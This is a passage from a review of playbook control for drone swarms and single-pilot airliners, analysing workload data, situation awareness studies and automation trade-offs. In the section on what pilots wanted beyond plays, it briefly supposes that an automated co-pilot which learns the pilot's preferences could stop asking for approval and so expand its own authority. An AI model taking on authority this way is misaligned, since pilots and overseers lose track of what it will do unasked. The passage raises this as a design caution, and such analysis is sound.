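The saving shrinks whenever a robot needs individual attention. That happened often at Fort Campbell, because launching many robots at once left many of them blocked.

### Estimating workload from the body

Adams and Jamison Heard had developed an algorithm that divides workload into five components. Sensors on the commander and a noise meter on the table supplied the data. For each 30-second window, the software calculated each signal's average, how much it varied and whether it was rising or falling. Separate neural networks estimated the components from these figures, and the algorithm combined the estimates into an overall score every five seconds. A score of 60 or more counted as overload, and 25 or less as underload.

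The exercise was hard on the equipment:

| Component | Source | Problem at the exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | Heart rate, its variability, changes in noise | The noise meter failed during every shift |
| Auditory | Changes in noise | The same failure |
| Speech | Pitch, loudness, speaking rate and voice activity | Little or no recording on six of the twelve shifts |
| Physical | Heart rate, breathing, posture | Stress seems to have raised the estimate |
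| Visual | A value from an earlier workload model | The commander could not wear an eye tracker with the headset |

The team replaced missing noise readings with random values drawn from around the average of the good ones. For the missing speech and visual components, it used average values from a model of a person supervising a single simulated aircraft, then rescaled the total:

Overall workload = 100 × (measured components + substituted components) ÷ 70.4

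The substituted visual value matters most, because Adams and colleagues expected vision to be a main source of the commander's workload. Suppose the measured components add up to 27 and the visual value is fixed at 10. The score is 100 × 37 ÷ 70.4, or about 53, which is normal. If the real visual load rose to 16, the true score would be about 61, which is overload, but the algorithm would still report 53. Stress causes the opposite error, because it makes the physical component look too high. The estimates therefore show when a commander became busier more reliably than they show how much of the time the commander was overloaded.

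### How often the commanders were overloaded

Two commanders took turns, and the team collected workload data on 12 of its 20 shifts. Because of rain, four of those 12 took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated robots. Of 12,181 usable workload estimates, 377 (3.1 per cent) were in overload. (The paper's figure of 3.2 per cent apparently comes from dividing by the 11,804 normal estimates instead of the total.) At five seconds per estimate, the commanders were in overload for about 31 minutes in 17 hours. No estimate fell into underload.

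Adams and colleagues plot the plays issued in each minute of selected shifts but give no total. On 16 November, the opening plan contained eight plays, each for several robots. About 20 minutes later, the commander created and issued 14 more within about a minute.

That shift also shows how far a single shift could differ from the overall average. Distinguished visitors were watching, and the team wanted as many robots moving as possible. During the first 35 minutes, 70 of 432 estimates (16.2 per cent) were in overload. Two later shifts included in the average used only about 30 robots each.

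Some of the commander's hardest work that day was answering questions about the current state of the swarm, which are level 1 questions in Endsley's scheme. The highest score of the shift came while the commander was trying to find out which robots were still blocked, and whether those coming back had finished their work or been neutralised. During the longest unbroken overload, which lasted 3 minutes 35 seconds, the commander was trying to establish how many robots were still active and how many drones needed new batteries.

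The commanders' own ratings were generally lower than the algorithm's estimates. An experimenter asked for ratings about every ten minutes, but on 17 November, because of a distraction, missed the only planned rating that would have coincided with a high estimate. The most informative self-ratings may also be the most likely to be missed.

### What the figure of 100 counts

More robots were in the launch area than set off, and the number working at any moment could be smaller still. Many robots existed only in software. The commander's display treated them like physical ones, but they could not get blocked, and a mistake with them could not hurt anyone.

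| Shift | Commanders | Robots available | Robots used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 November | 1 | 91 physical, with 30 simulated added later | 74 different physical robots in the first 35 minutes; 103 different robots after the simulated ones joined |
| 17 November, midday | 1 | 118 physical planned; later 125 simulated, then 81 physical and 30 simulated | More than 100 simulated robots with tasks at one time |
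| 18 November, afternoon | 2 | 140 physical and 50 simulated | 110 different robots |

On 16 November, 91 physical robots were available, so at least 12 of the 103 must have been simulated. The number active at once also fell steeply after the first launch because enemy tags neutralised many robots. On 17 November, high winds and network failures kept the planned 118 robots from flying together. The shift with 140 physical robots had two commanders, who divided the site between them.

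The exercise shows one person directing several dozen physical robots, or more than 100 counting simulated ones. That is many more than the eight to twelve that Taranta and colleagues cite from earlier research on one-person control. However, no shift with workload data shows one commander sending out 100 physical robots, let alone keeping 100 active at once.

### The people around the commander

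Adams and colleagues describe the commander as the only person responsible for deploying the swarm, but another team member could specify the mission plan and the plays to issue, including which building to inspect. Other people ran the dispatcher, watched for hazards and changed the batteries. One walked through the launch area with a Bluetooth device to revive neutralised drones. The experimenter passed on radio messages that needed the commander's response.

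The other OFFSET team, whose system was called RISE, reported an even higher ratio. Taranta and colleagues say one user controlled 174 robots at the final exercise, 84 in the air and 90 on the ground. That ratio includes only the person at the controls. The team had settled on five human roles, based partly on how much one person could handle without overload. The commander set objectives and revised the plan, while a separate operator turned it into plays. A "swarm health engineer" monitored the network and the condition of individual robots, and an operations officer led the support crew.

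Dividing the work this way may be more useful to a designer than pursuing a higher ratio. It gives someone else the task that overloaded CCAST's commander, which was keeping track of which robots were still working.

### Completing the mission without knowing about the robots

Adams and colleagues did not measure situation awareness. They say the commanders completed their missions, but they report no mission score. A good score would be weak evidence of awareness anyway, because a swarm has spare robots. If three of ten drones inspecting a building drop out, the other seven may still finish the job without the commander noticing the loss.

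The commander's picture of the swarm could fall well behind events, as it did on 17 November. The commander launched the mission plan at 13:31, but the headset was not receiving the robots' positions. Almost immediately, drones of one older model began falling out of the sky, probably because of the wind. Team members asked the commander to recall them, but the commander could not issue the order until the data came back, and began trying at 13:37. Even a vigilant commander could not have seen the failures on a display with no data, so safety depended on people who could see the aircraft.

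The other commander described tasking robots when their reported positions were at least half a minute out of date: "We were flying blind." Plays made this possible because a commander can order a building searched without knowing where any particular drone is. Plays may let work continue after the commander has lost situation awareness, which helps if the drones can operate safely on their own but is otherwise dangerous.

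The same commander felt "red lined" when automatic selection of robots became unusable. The dispatcher assigned physical and simulated drones to the same play, and on one shift the commander had to pick out only the simulated ones, knowing that a mistake might endanger the safety crew. This was an unusual kind of non-optimal play environment, because the plays suited the task but chose robots in a way that didn't work for the launch area. The commander could fall back to finer control, as in the earlier drone experiments, but with this many robots it took nearly all the commander's attention.

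Those remarks are the closest the exercise comes to a comparison between plays and more detailed control. No commander ran the same mission without plays, or with half as many robots. In the last shift, the recorded commander shared the work and never reached overload, but network faults also left that commander waiting for long stretches, so the shift can't show whether sharing the work made the difference. Like the Army's demonstrations with real vehicles, the exercise can show that something is possible, but not that plays caused it or that one commander does as well as two. Both commanders had also helped to develop the system and used its interface for three to eight hours a week. Adams called the work "the first step" toward the data that large delivery fleets would need.

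### Later tests of the same claim

Some later researchers question whether a ratio is the right thing to look for. Oregon State University and the drone-delivery company Wing designed a simulator experiment that varied the number of drones, the number of launch sites and the unexpected events facing one pilot. *OSU-Wing PIC Phase I Evaluation* (2024) argues that the ratio of drones to pilots is unlikely to limit the pilot when drones can handle surprises predictably on their own. Mallampati, Bhagat Smith and colleagues examine the same question in *Workload Modeling for 1:N UAS Delivery Operations* (2025).

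With less capable aircraft or a harder job, the number can be very small. Brinkmann reports in *Aerospace America* that researchers in tests at NASA's Langley Research Center considered more than four aircraft problematic, though one of them cautioned that the limit depends on the operator's task. Oregon State University's *Drones for disaster response* likewise reports success with four aircraft in complex situations. Both figures are compatible with the OFFSET result, because CCAST's commander was not responsible for the safe flight of each drone in the same way.

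*FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), a much smaller study, includes the measurement missing from OFFSET. Six experienced drone pilots used a mixed-reality sand table to supervise 5, 10 and 15 simulated drones inspecting buildings. The researchers froze the simulation three times in each seven-minute mission and asked SAGAT questions, some about the mission and others about the drones. The last row of the table multiplies the average number of inspection points per drone by the number of drones.

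| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Awareness of drone status (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Self-rated workload (1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Inspection points covered, out of 532 | 198 | 382 | about 482 |

With 15 drones instead of five, the fleet covered more than twice as many points, but the pilots knew considerably less about the drones. The amount of work completed was therefore a poor measure of the pilots' awareness.

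The mission scores may also make the larger fleets look better than they were. Pilots got better at saying which buildings had drones working on them, but with 15 drones and only five buildings, "all of them" is a good guess. Their understanding of how many buildings had finished surfaces fell from 0.85 to 0.58. With six pilots, small differences mean little. The larger fleets were also more troublesome because the number of GPS faults rose with the number of drones.

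FleetScape's pilots could fly a drone by hand, reroute it or leave it on automatic inspection, but they had no plays for groups of drones. With 15 drones, one pilot stopped trying to improve the inspection strategy and concentrated on keeping the drones safe. Several pilots wanted to plan paths before take-off, and two suggested grouping the drones by building. CCAST already allowed both. Plays might therefore have reduced the pilots' workload, but it is unclear whether they would have restored the lost awareness.

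Sudden changes in the number of robots, like those at Fort Campbell when a wave launched or enemy tags neutralised it, may also make a swarm harder to track. In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026), Hunt, Landowska and colleagues showed 34 people seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants had to name its colour. When a clip had at least eight more drones than the one before, accuracy tended to be lower than when the same number of drones had appeared twice in a row, but workload ratings did not rise to match. Participants had no plays to call, but the result suggests that a normal workload score does not prove a commander is keeping track of the swarm.

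## Plays for a single airline pilot and an automated teammate

Researchers on single-pilot operations want to use plays to help one pilot fly an airliner that now takes two. Drone researchers used them to let one person control more aircraft. Unlike a drone operator, an airline pilot who calls a play is aboard the aircraft that carries it out. Airliners once carried a navigator, a radio operator and a flight engineer as well as two pilots. Better equipment replaced those three, and it could replace the second pilot too.

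*Toward Human–Autonomy Teaming in Single-Pilot Operations* (Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa, 2021) distinguishes two ways of operating an airliner with one pilot in the cockpit. In reduced-crew operations, the second pilot rests outside the cockpit and returns when the workload is high. In single-pilot operations, only one pilot is on board, and an automated teammate takes over many of the second pilot's functions, with more support from the ground. The European regulator, EASA, calls a version of the first "extended minimum-crew operations", in which one pilot flies alone during the cruise.

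Airlines use neither arrangement today. US rules for scheduled airlines have long required at least two pilots. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) implementation in the Design* (2023) cites roadmaps that put the first certified AI assistance for pilots in 2025 and full autonomy around 2035, but these roadmaps do not authorize single-pilot flights. *Single-pilot airline operations* suggests that engineers may solve the technical and safety problems, and that operational problems may then determine whether the idea is viable.

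### Two partners, one aircraft

A drone operator can often divide the work by vehicle, leaving three aircraft to the software and steering a fourth by hand. An airline pilot and the software share one aircraft, so they have to divide the tasks of flying it, often at the same moment. If the pilot starts to descend while the software is calculating fuel for the cruising altitude, the result will be out of date before it appears. The pilot may also skip a checklist item, wrongly believing that the software has dealt with it.

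An airline pilot also has no spare aircraft, so has to fix a failing play or take over. CCAST's commander lost many robots to enemy tags but could still send others.

Airline crews already work from written checklists and train in crew resource management, a set of methods for communicating, sharing decisions and catching each other's errors. The designer therefore has much of the shared task model before anyone writes software. But a planner that could choose among eight forms of "Ground Attack" has much less choice when an approved procedure fixes the steps and their order.

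In *Comparison and synthesis of two aerospace case studies*, Tokadlı and Dorneich (2023) point out that with two pilots, each can notice if the other needs medical attention, but with a single pilot, the software would have to do this. They want the automated teammate to detect an incapacitated pilot, take over the pilot's tasks and alert the ground.

Playbook control can't solve this problem alone, because an unconscious pilot can't call a play. This part of the system would have to be adaptive, meaning that the software itself would change the division of work. That fits awkwardly with another of their conclusions, that the human should have the final say. If the software wrongly classified a silent pilot as unconscious, it would take authority from a pilot who should still have it.

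### The evaluation with twenty pilots

In a second 2021 paper, Tokadlı, Dorneich and Matessa tried out a playbook interface for a single airline pilot and an automated teammate. To prepare, they had reviewed documents and interviewed four licensed pilots about how crews fly and make decisions now. They used this to model today's two-pilot flight, then extended the model to single-pilot flight with an automated teammate to find tasks and coordination that would break down without the second pilot. The three parts of the single-pilot model are coordinating the pilot, the automated teammate and the ground team; managing the aircraft's systems; and managing the flight itself. They used this model to write 33 requirements for a system that could fill the gaps.

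The prototype was a single-pilot cockpit in a modular flight simulator, with an automated co-pilot. The pilot directed the co-pilot by calling plays and could modify them, so the division of work could change during the flight. Twenty pilots used it, gave their opinions and compared the experience with working alongside a human. The main findings were:

| Subject | What the pilots reported |
|---|---|
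| Their own role | They became supervisors, monitoring the flight and the automated co-pilot |
| Delegation | They were willing to hand over as many tasks as possible |
| Workload | They did not feel that it would rise much compared with a two-pilot crew |
| Knowing what the co-pilot was doing | They relied on the playbook interface to follow its actions and reasons |
| Acceptance | They preferred the playbook interface for working with the automated co-pilot, but still preferred a human co-pilot to an automated one |

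None of these findings is a measure of how well the pilots flew. The workload finding also depends on the delegation finding, because the pilots expected to cope by handing over most of the work. A pilot who does that mainly watches, so delegating enough to keep the workload acceptable could also reduce the pilot's situation awareness.

More encouragingly, the pilots used the interface to follow the co-pilot's reasoning. This suggests that a playbook display can show users the automation's reasoning as well as let them give it orders, as the designers of the 2002 planner had hoped. But the finding only shows where pilots looked for an explanation, and a pilot can read a clear explanation and still miss that the recommended runway is too short.

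In discussions after the flights, the pilots struggled to tell "autonomy" from "automation". Tokadlı and Dorneich use "automation" for a system that does what its programmers specified, and "autonomy" for one that can set goals, learn and act more independently. They attribute the confusion to the co-pilot's lack of human-like characteristics. But the pilots may have been right to find the two hard to separate, because a co-pilot that carries out named plays within agreed limits has a lot in common with good automation, and those limits make it predictable.

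### A diversion, step by step

A diversion is a landing somewhere other than the planned destination. The hypothetical example below arranges requirements from Tokadlı and Dorneich in the order a pilot might encounter them after a storm closes the destination airport. The confirmation points are an interpretation of the pilots' wish to keep final authority.

| Step | Automated co-pilot | Pilot | Must the pilot confirm? |
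|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing the problem | Monitors the aircraft and its surroundings, raises an alert and reports the situation | Checks the report | No |
| Calling the play | Suggests a diversion | Calls "Divert" and adds any limits, such as a long runway | The call is the confirmation |
| Choosing an airport | Compares the options, recommends one and shows the reasons | Accepts it or asks for another | Yes |
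| Sharing the tasks | Recommends who should do what and marks the shared items on the checklist | Accepts or rearranges them | Yes |
| Flying the new route | Prepares the route, updates the ground team and carries out its share of the checklist | Speaks to air traffic control, does the remaining items and monitors the flight | Yes, before the aircraft turns |
| Dealing with changes | Reports new problems and proposes a response | Decides what to do | Yes for a new airport; less clear for smaller changes |

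The pilot's extra limits serve the same purpose as stipulations in the 2002 planner. Asking for a long runway and a nearby hospital might reduce ten possible airports to two, few enough for a busy pilot to compare properly. The pilot can also check the recommendation against those requirements.

The last row is the hardest to design. The requirements allow the automated teammate to change who does what before or during the work, and to notify the pilot "for approval or awareness". If every change needs approval, the software may interrupt a pilot who is busy preparing to land. If the software only sends a notice, the pilot may miss it and keep assuming the old division of tasks, which is how mode errors arise.

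Miller's proposal to set authority separately for each subtask is one possible solution. The software could take over a routine systems check and just inform the pilot, but would need the pilot's explicit approval before taking over the flight path. The pilot would then have to remember which tasks require approval, so the exceptions should probably be few and the same on every flight.

Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR, 2025) tested a display that shows which tasks are pending and whether the pilot or the assistance system should do each one. They tracked pilots' eyes, recorded who the pilots thought should do each task, and studied workload and situation awareness. Their initial results indicate that the display can support work in the cockpit.

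"Divert" could also be the wrong play. With smoke in the cabin, the pilot may need the nearest usable runway at once and have no time to compare airports carefully. Tokadlı and Dorneich want the teammate to report when a procedure isn't resolving an unusual situation, which would help with the mismatch between play and situation that drone operators had to discover for themselves. They also want the teammate to be able to generate new procedures for such situations. That goes well beyond playbook control, in which both partners know each play in advance. The pilot would have to understand and check a new procedure during the emergency.

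### What the pilots wanted beyond plays

The pilots' main complaint was that the automated co-pilot didn't take part in decisions as a human colleague would. In Tokadlı and colleagues' evaluation interviews, human-like communication emerged as critical to making decisions together. A captain can say to a first officer, "I don't like the look of that airport," and get a useful answer. A menu of plays offers no way to make that remark, because the captain hasn't yet decided what to ask for.

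Plays help people who know what they want done to say it quickly, but a second pilot also helps to work out what should be done. This may be the most important difference between the cockpit and the drone experiments. The pilots interviewed before the evaluation stressed this kind of judgement, and said they can assume a certain level of it in a colleague because they know what training that colleague has had. They have no such basis for assessing an automated teammate, at least at first.

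To see which wishes were common to different kinds of flying, Tokadlı and Dorneich compared the cockpit study with one of their own on long space missions and with 12 papers from 2019 to 2023. They ended up with 36 requirements, covering teamwork, the teammate's capabilities, the allocation of tasks, the interface and training. They also recommend several characteristics that go further than an ordinary control panel:

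- Conversation should run in both directions, and the teammate should explain its actions.
- The teammate should have a physical presence. Pilots often confirm that a colleague has done a checklist item by seeing the colleague move.
- It should learn the pilot's preferences, so that it stops asking permission for similar tasks.

These are mostly things that people said they wanted or that made a machine seem more like a teammate, which is not the same as making a flight safer. Tokadlı and Dorneich note that human-like looks and behaviour raise expectations of what a system can do, and that people trust and use it less over time if it fails to meet them.

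Learning the pilot's preferences has another drawback. If the system stops asking for approval after the pilot has approved enough similar actions, it has expanded its own authority, and the pilot may not know which actions it will now take without asking. It might classify a diversion as similar to an earlier one when the pilot considers the two quite different. A fixed set of plays is less convenient but easier to predict.

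The space study gives some reason to think that conversation alone would not be enough. Forty-four participants worked in a simulated Mars station with an automated assistant. The "centralised" version of the assistant gave all its information through a single text and audio interface. The "distributed" version gave the same information and also showed its actions graphically across the displays.

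Participants resolved events faster with the centralised version when workload was low, and with the distributed version when it was high. They said that they could see what the assistant was doing and why, so they didn't have to work it out. The experiment did not compare a talking assistant with a silent one, and its setting was a Mars station rather than a cockpit. Still, workload is high during a diversion in bad weather, and the result suggests that a talking co-pilot should also have a display that shows its actions.

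Other researchers have tested spoken help for a single pilot more directly. *Human intelligent machine teaming in single pilot operation* assesses pilots' situation awareness and workload in a complex flight scenario with an assistant that takes the co-pilot's place. A person played the AI's part in the conversation. This is a sensible way to test whether a capable speaking partner would help, but it doesn't show whether software could be that partner. DLR (2025) has also studied AIR-DA, a digital assistant that helps pilots follow instructions from air traffic control. One question was how much pilots need to know about the AI to trust it.

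### How much of the method carried over

The evaluation shows that the basic method can work outside the control of uncrewed vehicles. The developers turned cockpit tasks into plays that pilots could call and change, and pilots could use the interface to follow what the automation was doing. Other researchers also treat uncrewed aircraft and cockpits as related. In *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, Shively, Brandt and colleagues group uncrewed aircraft, advanced cockpits and air traffic management as areas where automation is increasing dramatically and people will still be needed.

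The twenty participants were also better able to judge the idea than the gamers in Fern's drone experiment. They knew what a good co-pilot does, so inexperience with the work is unlikely to explain why they preferred a human one. Their preference might partly reflect how new the automation was to them. Some changed their views on automated co-pilots after using the prototype, although they still wanted a human beside them.

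A simulator session is a much weaker test of whether pilots stay in the loop. The pilots had no time to grow complacent over months of successful plays, and they knew that nobody would die if they missed something. Their opinions can show whether the interface makes sense to pilots. Whether one pilot with plays is as safe as two pilots depends on rare events, such as a bad recommendation that a second person would have questioned. An experimenter could have the automated co-pilot recommend an unsuitable airport and compare how often single pilots and two-pilot crews accept it.

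## What the cases show about situation awareness and staying in the loop

None of the playbook studies, from the 2002 mission planner to the airline cockpit, did all three things: compare playbook control with another way of giving orders, test awareness directly, and include a failure for the operator to catch. In the table, "missing" means that the main results include no measurement of awareness. FleetScape had no plays for groups of drones, but it belongs here because its researchers tested awareness directly with SAGAT questions.

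| Case | Compared with | Awareness measure | Failure or poor fit | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 mission planner | Nothing | Missing | None staged | A working prototype, not tested on operators |
| RoboFlag | Waypoints, or waypoints and plays together | Self-ratings only | Not controlled | Mixed control helped in some games; plays alone were slower than waypoints alone |
| MUSIM, 2009 | Separate steps; scripts | Missing | None staged | Faster attacks and lower workload |
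| MUSIM, 2010 | Lower levels of delegation | Missing | One event that no high-level play suited | Fastest response with the most powerful plays plus manual control |
| MUSIM, pairs of operators | Manual control; sensor tools | Missing | None staged | Higher score than with sensor tools, but not reliably higher than with manual control |
| IMPACT | A conventional station | Missing | None staged | Better on several mission measures |
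| OFFSET (CCAST) | Nothing | Missing | Unplanned faults | One person directed several dozen physical robots |
| Airline cockpit | Pilots' experience of human co-pilots | Opinions only | None reported | Pilots used the play display to follow the co-pilot's reasoning |
| FleetScape | 5, 10 and 15 drones | SAGAT | GPS faults | Awareness of drone status fell in the larger fleets |

The 2010 experiment comes closest to testing whether plays keep people in the loop, but its main result is a response time, which does not show what operators knew before the event. The dispute over this question therefore rests largely on argument and on experiments with other kinds of automation.

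### What a shared play gives the operator

In *Trust and Delegation*, Miller describes delegation as a contract. The supervisor sets limits and agrees not to blame a subordinate who stays within them. An operator who calls "Route Recon" has chosen the goal and knows what counts as carrying it out, and so has a standard for judging the drones' progress.

The standard also helps the operator diagnose problems. If a drone leaves the road, the instruction may never have arrived, the software may define a term differently, or the drone may be unable to do the job. The operator can then repeat the instruction, reword it or choose another drone. Over time, the operator learns which drones are reliable at which tasks and can assign them accordingly.

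Miller also expects an agreed play to focus the operator's attention, because they can watch for departures from it instead of following every movement. On this view, an operator might fail a SAGAT question about a drone's fuel and still react immediately when the drone turns the wrong way. A test of this claim therefore has to include departures from the play as well as general questions about the situation.

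Under this contract, though, Miller says the subordinate is not responsible for detecting a badly chosen instruction, however helpful that would be. When the truck drives off across a field, "Route Recon" stays within its limits and the operator loses the truck. Shared expectations should help an operator notice that the software is carrying out a play badly, but they help much less when the play was the wrong choice. Miller presented this as an argument, without experimental data, and wrote that delegation "is not a panacea".

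### What a queue of plays may cost

The National Academies committee expected situation awareness to fall because brief instructions let operators queue more tasks. CCAST's commander once issued 14 plays in about a minute. The robots then act on decisions the commander made earlier, for reasons that may no longer hold. The committee thought operators in this position would be less likely to notice that abnormal conditions required them to intervene.

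The committee drew on Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* for this concern. In Endsley's automation conundrum, "more" automation includes automation that covers more functions, runs for longer, has more authority or handles longer sequences of tasks. A play makes the sequence longer, and a queue of plays also makes the automation run for longer. Designers who save effort by building longer plays would therefore move toward the problem she describes.

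Situation awareness suffers more when people have other work to do. People generally use automation so that they can do something else, and their attention then goes to that. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving research, found that situation awareness deteriorated under automation, compared with manual driving, when drivers were engaged in other tasks. A highly automated car gives drivers more opportunity to turn to those tasks than adaptive cruise control does, since cruise control still requires them to watch the road. Playbook operators resemble the driver of the highly automated car, because the method is meant to give them time for other vehicles and decisions.

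Occasionally returning to manual control might not fully solve this. The committee cites a 2004 experiment by Kaber and Endsley in which the level of automation mainly affected awareness, while the share of time under automation mainly affected workload. If the same holds for plays, an operator who alternates between plays and waypoints may feel busier without being much better informed during the plays.

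Miller and the committee are partly making different comparisons. Miller's argument is a reason to expect operators to understand a named play better than a vague request. The committee's prediction is about what operators lose when they give up detailed control. Both would be right if operators using plays knew more than operators who only state goals but less than operators who place every waypoint.

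### More automation and worse recovery

The broader evidence on automation gives the committee's concern some support. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, describe how more automation improves routine performance but makes failures more damaging. They compare this to felling trees, since taller trees fall harder. "DOA" stands for degree of automation, which rises when software has more authority over a task or takes over later stages of it. The stages are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

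They had tested the idea in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 studies. For each study, they ranked the systems from least to most automated and checked whether the results followed the same order. A correlation of +1 means a measure always rose with automation, −1 that it always fell, and 0 that there was no consistent relation.

| Measure | Studies | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
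| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Self-rated workload | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The routine benefit is the firmest of these results. For awareness, five of the 11 studies pointed to a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement. The researchers also used one-sided tests, which can detect effects only in the predicted direction. Two-sided tests would double the p-values, and neither the loss of awareness nor the poorer recovery would then meet the usual 5 per cent threshold. Because the method uses ranks, it can't show how much awareness people lost.

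The trade-off looked much steeper in the six studies comparing software that analyses information with software that chooses the action. The correlation with routine performance rose to +0.68, and the correlation with recovery reached −0.90. Only two of the six studies contributed to the recovery figure, so its size is very uncertain.

In a play, the operator makes some of the choices and the software makes others. The operator decides to watch the road, while the software may select the drone, its path and how its camera sweeps. Operators who add stipulations make more of these choices themselves. But they do most of this at the start, and a play may then run for a long time. If choosing actions keeps people aware, the benefit could wear off well before the play ends.

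The recovery results also concern complete breakdowns, after which people had to do the automated task by hand. Such breakdowns usually give some sign that the automation has stopped, so the results provide little evidence about how people handle a play that keeps running smoothly in the wrong situation.

### The challenge from a nuclear control room

Most participants in those 18 studies were students doing laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that only four of the studies used anyone else. Three of the four measured awareness, and none found that the degree of automation affected it. Two of those three were tiny, one with six participants and the other with three per condition, so they could easily have missed an effect.

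In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) had licensed nuclear operating crews carry out realistic procedures with different degrees of automation in a full-scope power plant simulator. The crews' situation awareness rose as automation increased, and the expected effects on their workload and on how they handled failures did not appear.

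This setting is closer to playbook control than most laboratory tasks are. Miller compares a controller's commands in a nuclear plant to calling a play. Software that works through a written procedure follows a template that trained operators already know, so the result is what we would expect from his argument.

Wickens and colleagues raised five objections, which differ in how much they matter for plays:

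- **What failed.** A valve in the plant stuck, but the software that helped with the procedure kept working. A proper test of the trade-off would make the software fail. For playbook control, however, a problem in the world that leaves the software working as designed is an important case too.
- **How the researchers measured awareness.** Crews rated how important various plant readings were, which isn't the same as knowing the readings. A drone operator can know that fuel matters without knowing which drone is running out.
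- **What the crews said.** Operators reported more out-of-the-loop problems at higher degrees of automation, in line with the predicted trade-off.
- **How many crews took part.** Each condition had eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a difference in how they handled failures.
- **What the experiment left out.** It had no measure of routine performance, so it could not compare gains in normal conditions with losses after a failure.

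The awareness measure is the most serious weakness because it undermines the one positive finding. The small number of crews is a good reason not to conclude that automation had no effect on recovery, but it doesn't explain why awareness ratings rose. The crews also seem to have had no competing tasks, and after the first stuck valve they had reason to expect another. Both conditions would make it easier for them to stay in the loop than for a drone operator who has a full message window and a play that has worked for months.

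Wickens and colleagues accept that whether the trade-off applies to experts in complex work is still an open question. For a playbook designer, wrongly assuming that there will be no loss of awareness is the worse mistake, because it may leave an operator unable to step in, whereas planning for a loss that never occurs results in an unnecessary display. That is a reason for caution, though it doesn't show that expert playbook users do lose awareness.

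### Letting the operator choose the level

In 2021, Gloria Calhoun, one of the IMPACT researchers, reviewed studies comparing adaptable and adaptive automation. According to the National Academies committee, she found that adaptable automation generally did better on workload, task performance and users' preferences, although few studies had compared the two.

This supports leaving the choice of play to the operator, but it does not show that operators stay as aware as they would under manual control. People may do better when they change the level themselves than when software changes it, yet be less aware in both cases than under manual control. The committee's summary of her findings does not list situation awareness among the benefits.

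Adaptable automation also depends on the operator's awareness, which it is supposed to protect. An operator who doesn't know that the truck has left the road has no reason to cancel "Route Recon". Mixing adaptable and adaptive automation, as Miller and others suggested in 2005, might help. In a playbook system, the operator could still choose the play while the software monitored for signs that it needed attention.

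### Displays and alerts

According to slides from NASA, more automation causes greater problems when it fails. The slides propose that transparency, meaning displays that show what automation is doing and why, can reduce those problems by supporting situation awareness. Reviews of transparency research since 2020 have also reported that transparency can improve awareness and recovery from failures.

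The evidence from playbook systems is weaker. RoboFlag players rated their understanding only 0.12 points higher, out of seven, with the screen that showed each robot's type of play than with the other new screen, and the difference was not statistically significant. DLR's initial results for its cockpit task display were encouraging, but they do not show that the display helps pilots recover from a failure.

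The committee warned that transparency helps only once the operator is looking at the automation. People are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected, inconspicuous and away from the centre of their vision. One drone in twelve turning the wrong way at the edge of a map fits this description. An alert would have to draw the operator's attention to the display before the explanation could help.

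Plays are well suited to alerts because they define what should happen. IMPACT already warns that a vehicle will be late, and similar software could report that a drone has left its route or that its camera has lost the road. But these alerts will not trigger when the vehicles perfectly follow an unsuitable play.

To cover that case, designers could store the play's assumptions along with its steps. One assumption of "Route Recon" is that the traffic of interest stays on the road, so the software could warn the operator when a vehicle being tracked leaves it. This would work only for assumptions the designers had thought to write down and the sensors could check. Too many warnings would also interrupt the work the play had freed the operator to do.

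Workload is a poor trigger for such alerts. In the 2026 swarm experiment by Hunt and colleagues, people's accuracy could fall without a matching rise in their workload ratings, so software that relied on signs of strain might fail to alert an operator who had lost track. More direct triggers include a play that has run for a long time without a check or one that still needs confirmation.

### An experiment that could settle the question

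A decisive experiment would give three groups the same road to watch, the same five simulated drones and the same competing messages. One group would control the drones manually, setting waypoints and aiming cameras. Another would call plays and adjust them. The third would state only what it wanted to know and let the software choose the method. All three would have the same maps, progress displays and alerts, so that the effect of better screens could not be mistaken for an effect of plays.

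Participants would first complete several sessions without any failures, spread over a few weeks. This would give them time to become skilled and, perhaps, complacent. Each would then encounter one problem without warning:

- **A failure inside the play's scope.** A drone follows the road correctly, but its camera points several hundred metres short of the stretch it should be watching.
- **An event outside the play's scope.** The truck turns off across a field while the drones and cameras continue to follow the road as designed.

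All three groups would face the same physical events, including the groups with no plays to call. In the goal-only group, the software would also have chosen to watch the road, so that this group had the same blind spot. Neither problem would set off an alert in the main experiment. A later version could add alerts and measure how much they help.

The researchers would freeze the simulation at unpredictable times during the earlier sessions and ask SAGAT questions about the traffic and the drones. The most useful questions would ask participants to predict what a drone will do next, including if a vehicle leaves the road. For half of each group, the simulation would also freeze shortly before the problem began. Comparing the two halves would show whether the questions had made people more watchful.

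Direct questions about awareness are worth asking even though awareness and performance are related. The National Academies committee cites a 2021 meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where awareness predicted performance. But a relationship that holds on average may not hold for a particular control method, especially one in which the software performs most of the task.

The researchers should also measure the time participants take to notice a problem separately from the time they take to correct it, which neither the RoboFlag nor the MUSIM experiments did. Separate times would show whether plays help people spot a problem but slow them down when they take over. Recording how long each participant spent reviewing a play would distinguish those who studied the plan from those who called the play and turned their attention elsewhere.

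The competing arguments predict different results:

| If this is true | Camera points at the wrong stretch | Truck leaves the road |
|---|---|---|
| Shared expectations help | Play users notice sooner than goal-only users | Play users have little or no advantage |
| Queued tasks reduce awareness | Play users notice later than manual users | Play users notice later than manual users |
| Plays free attention for monitoring | Play users notice at least as soon as manual users | Play users notice at least as soon as manual users |

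The first two rows could both be true, which would place plays between manual and goal-only control.

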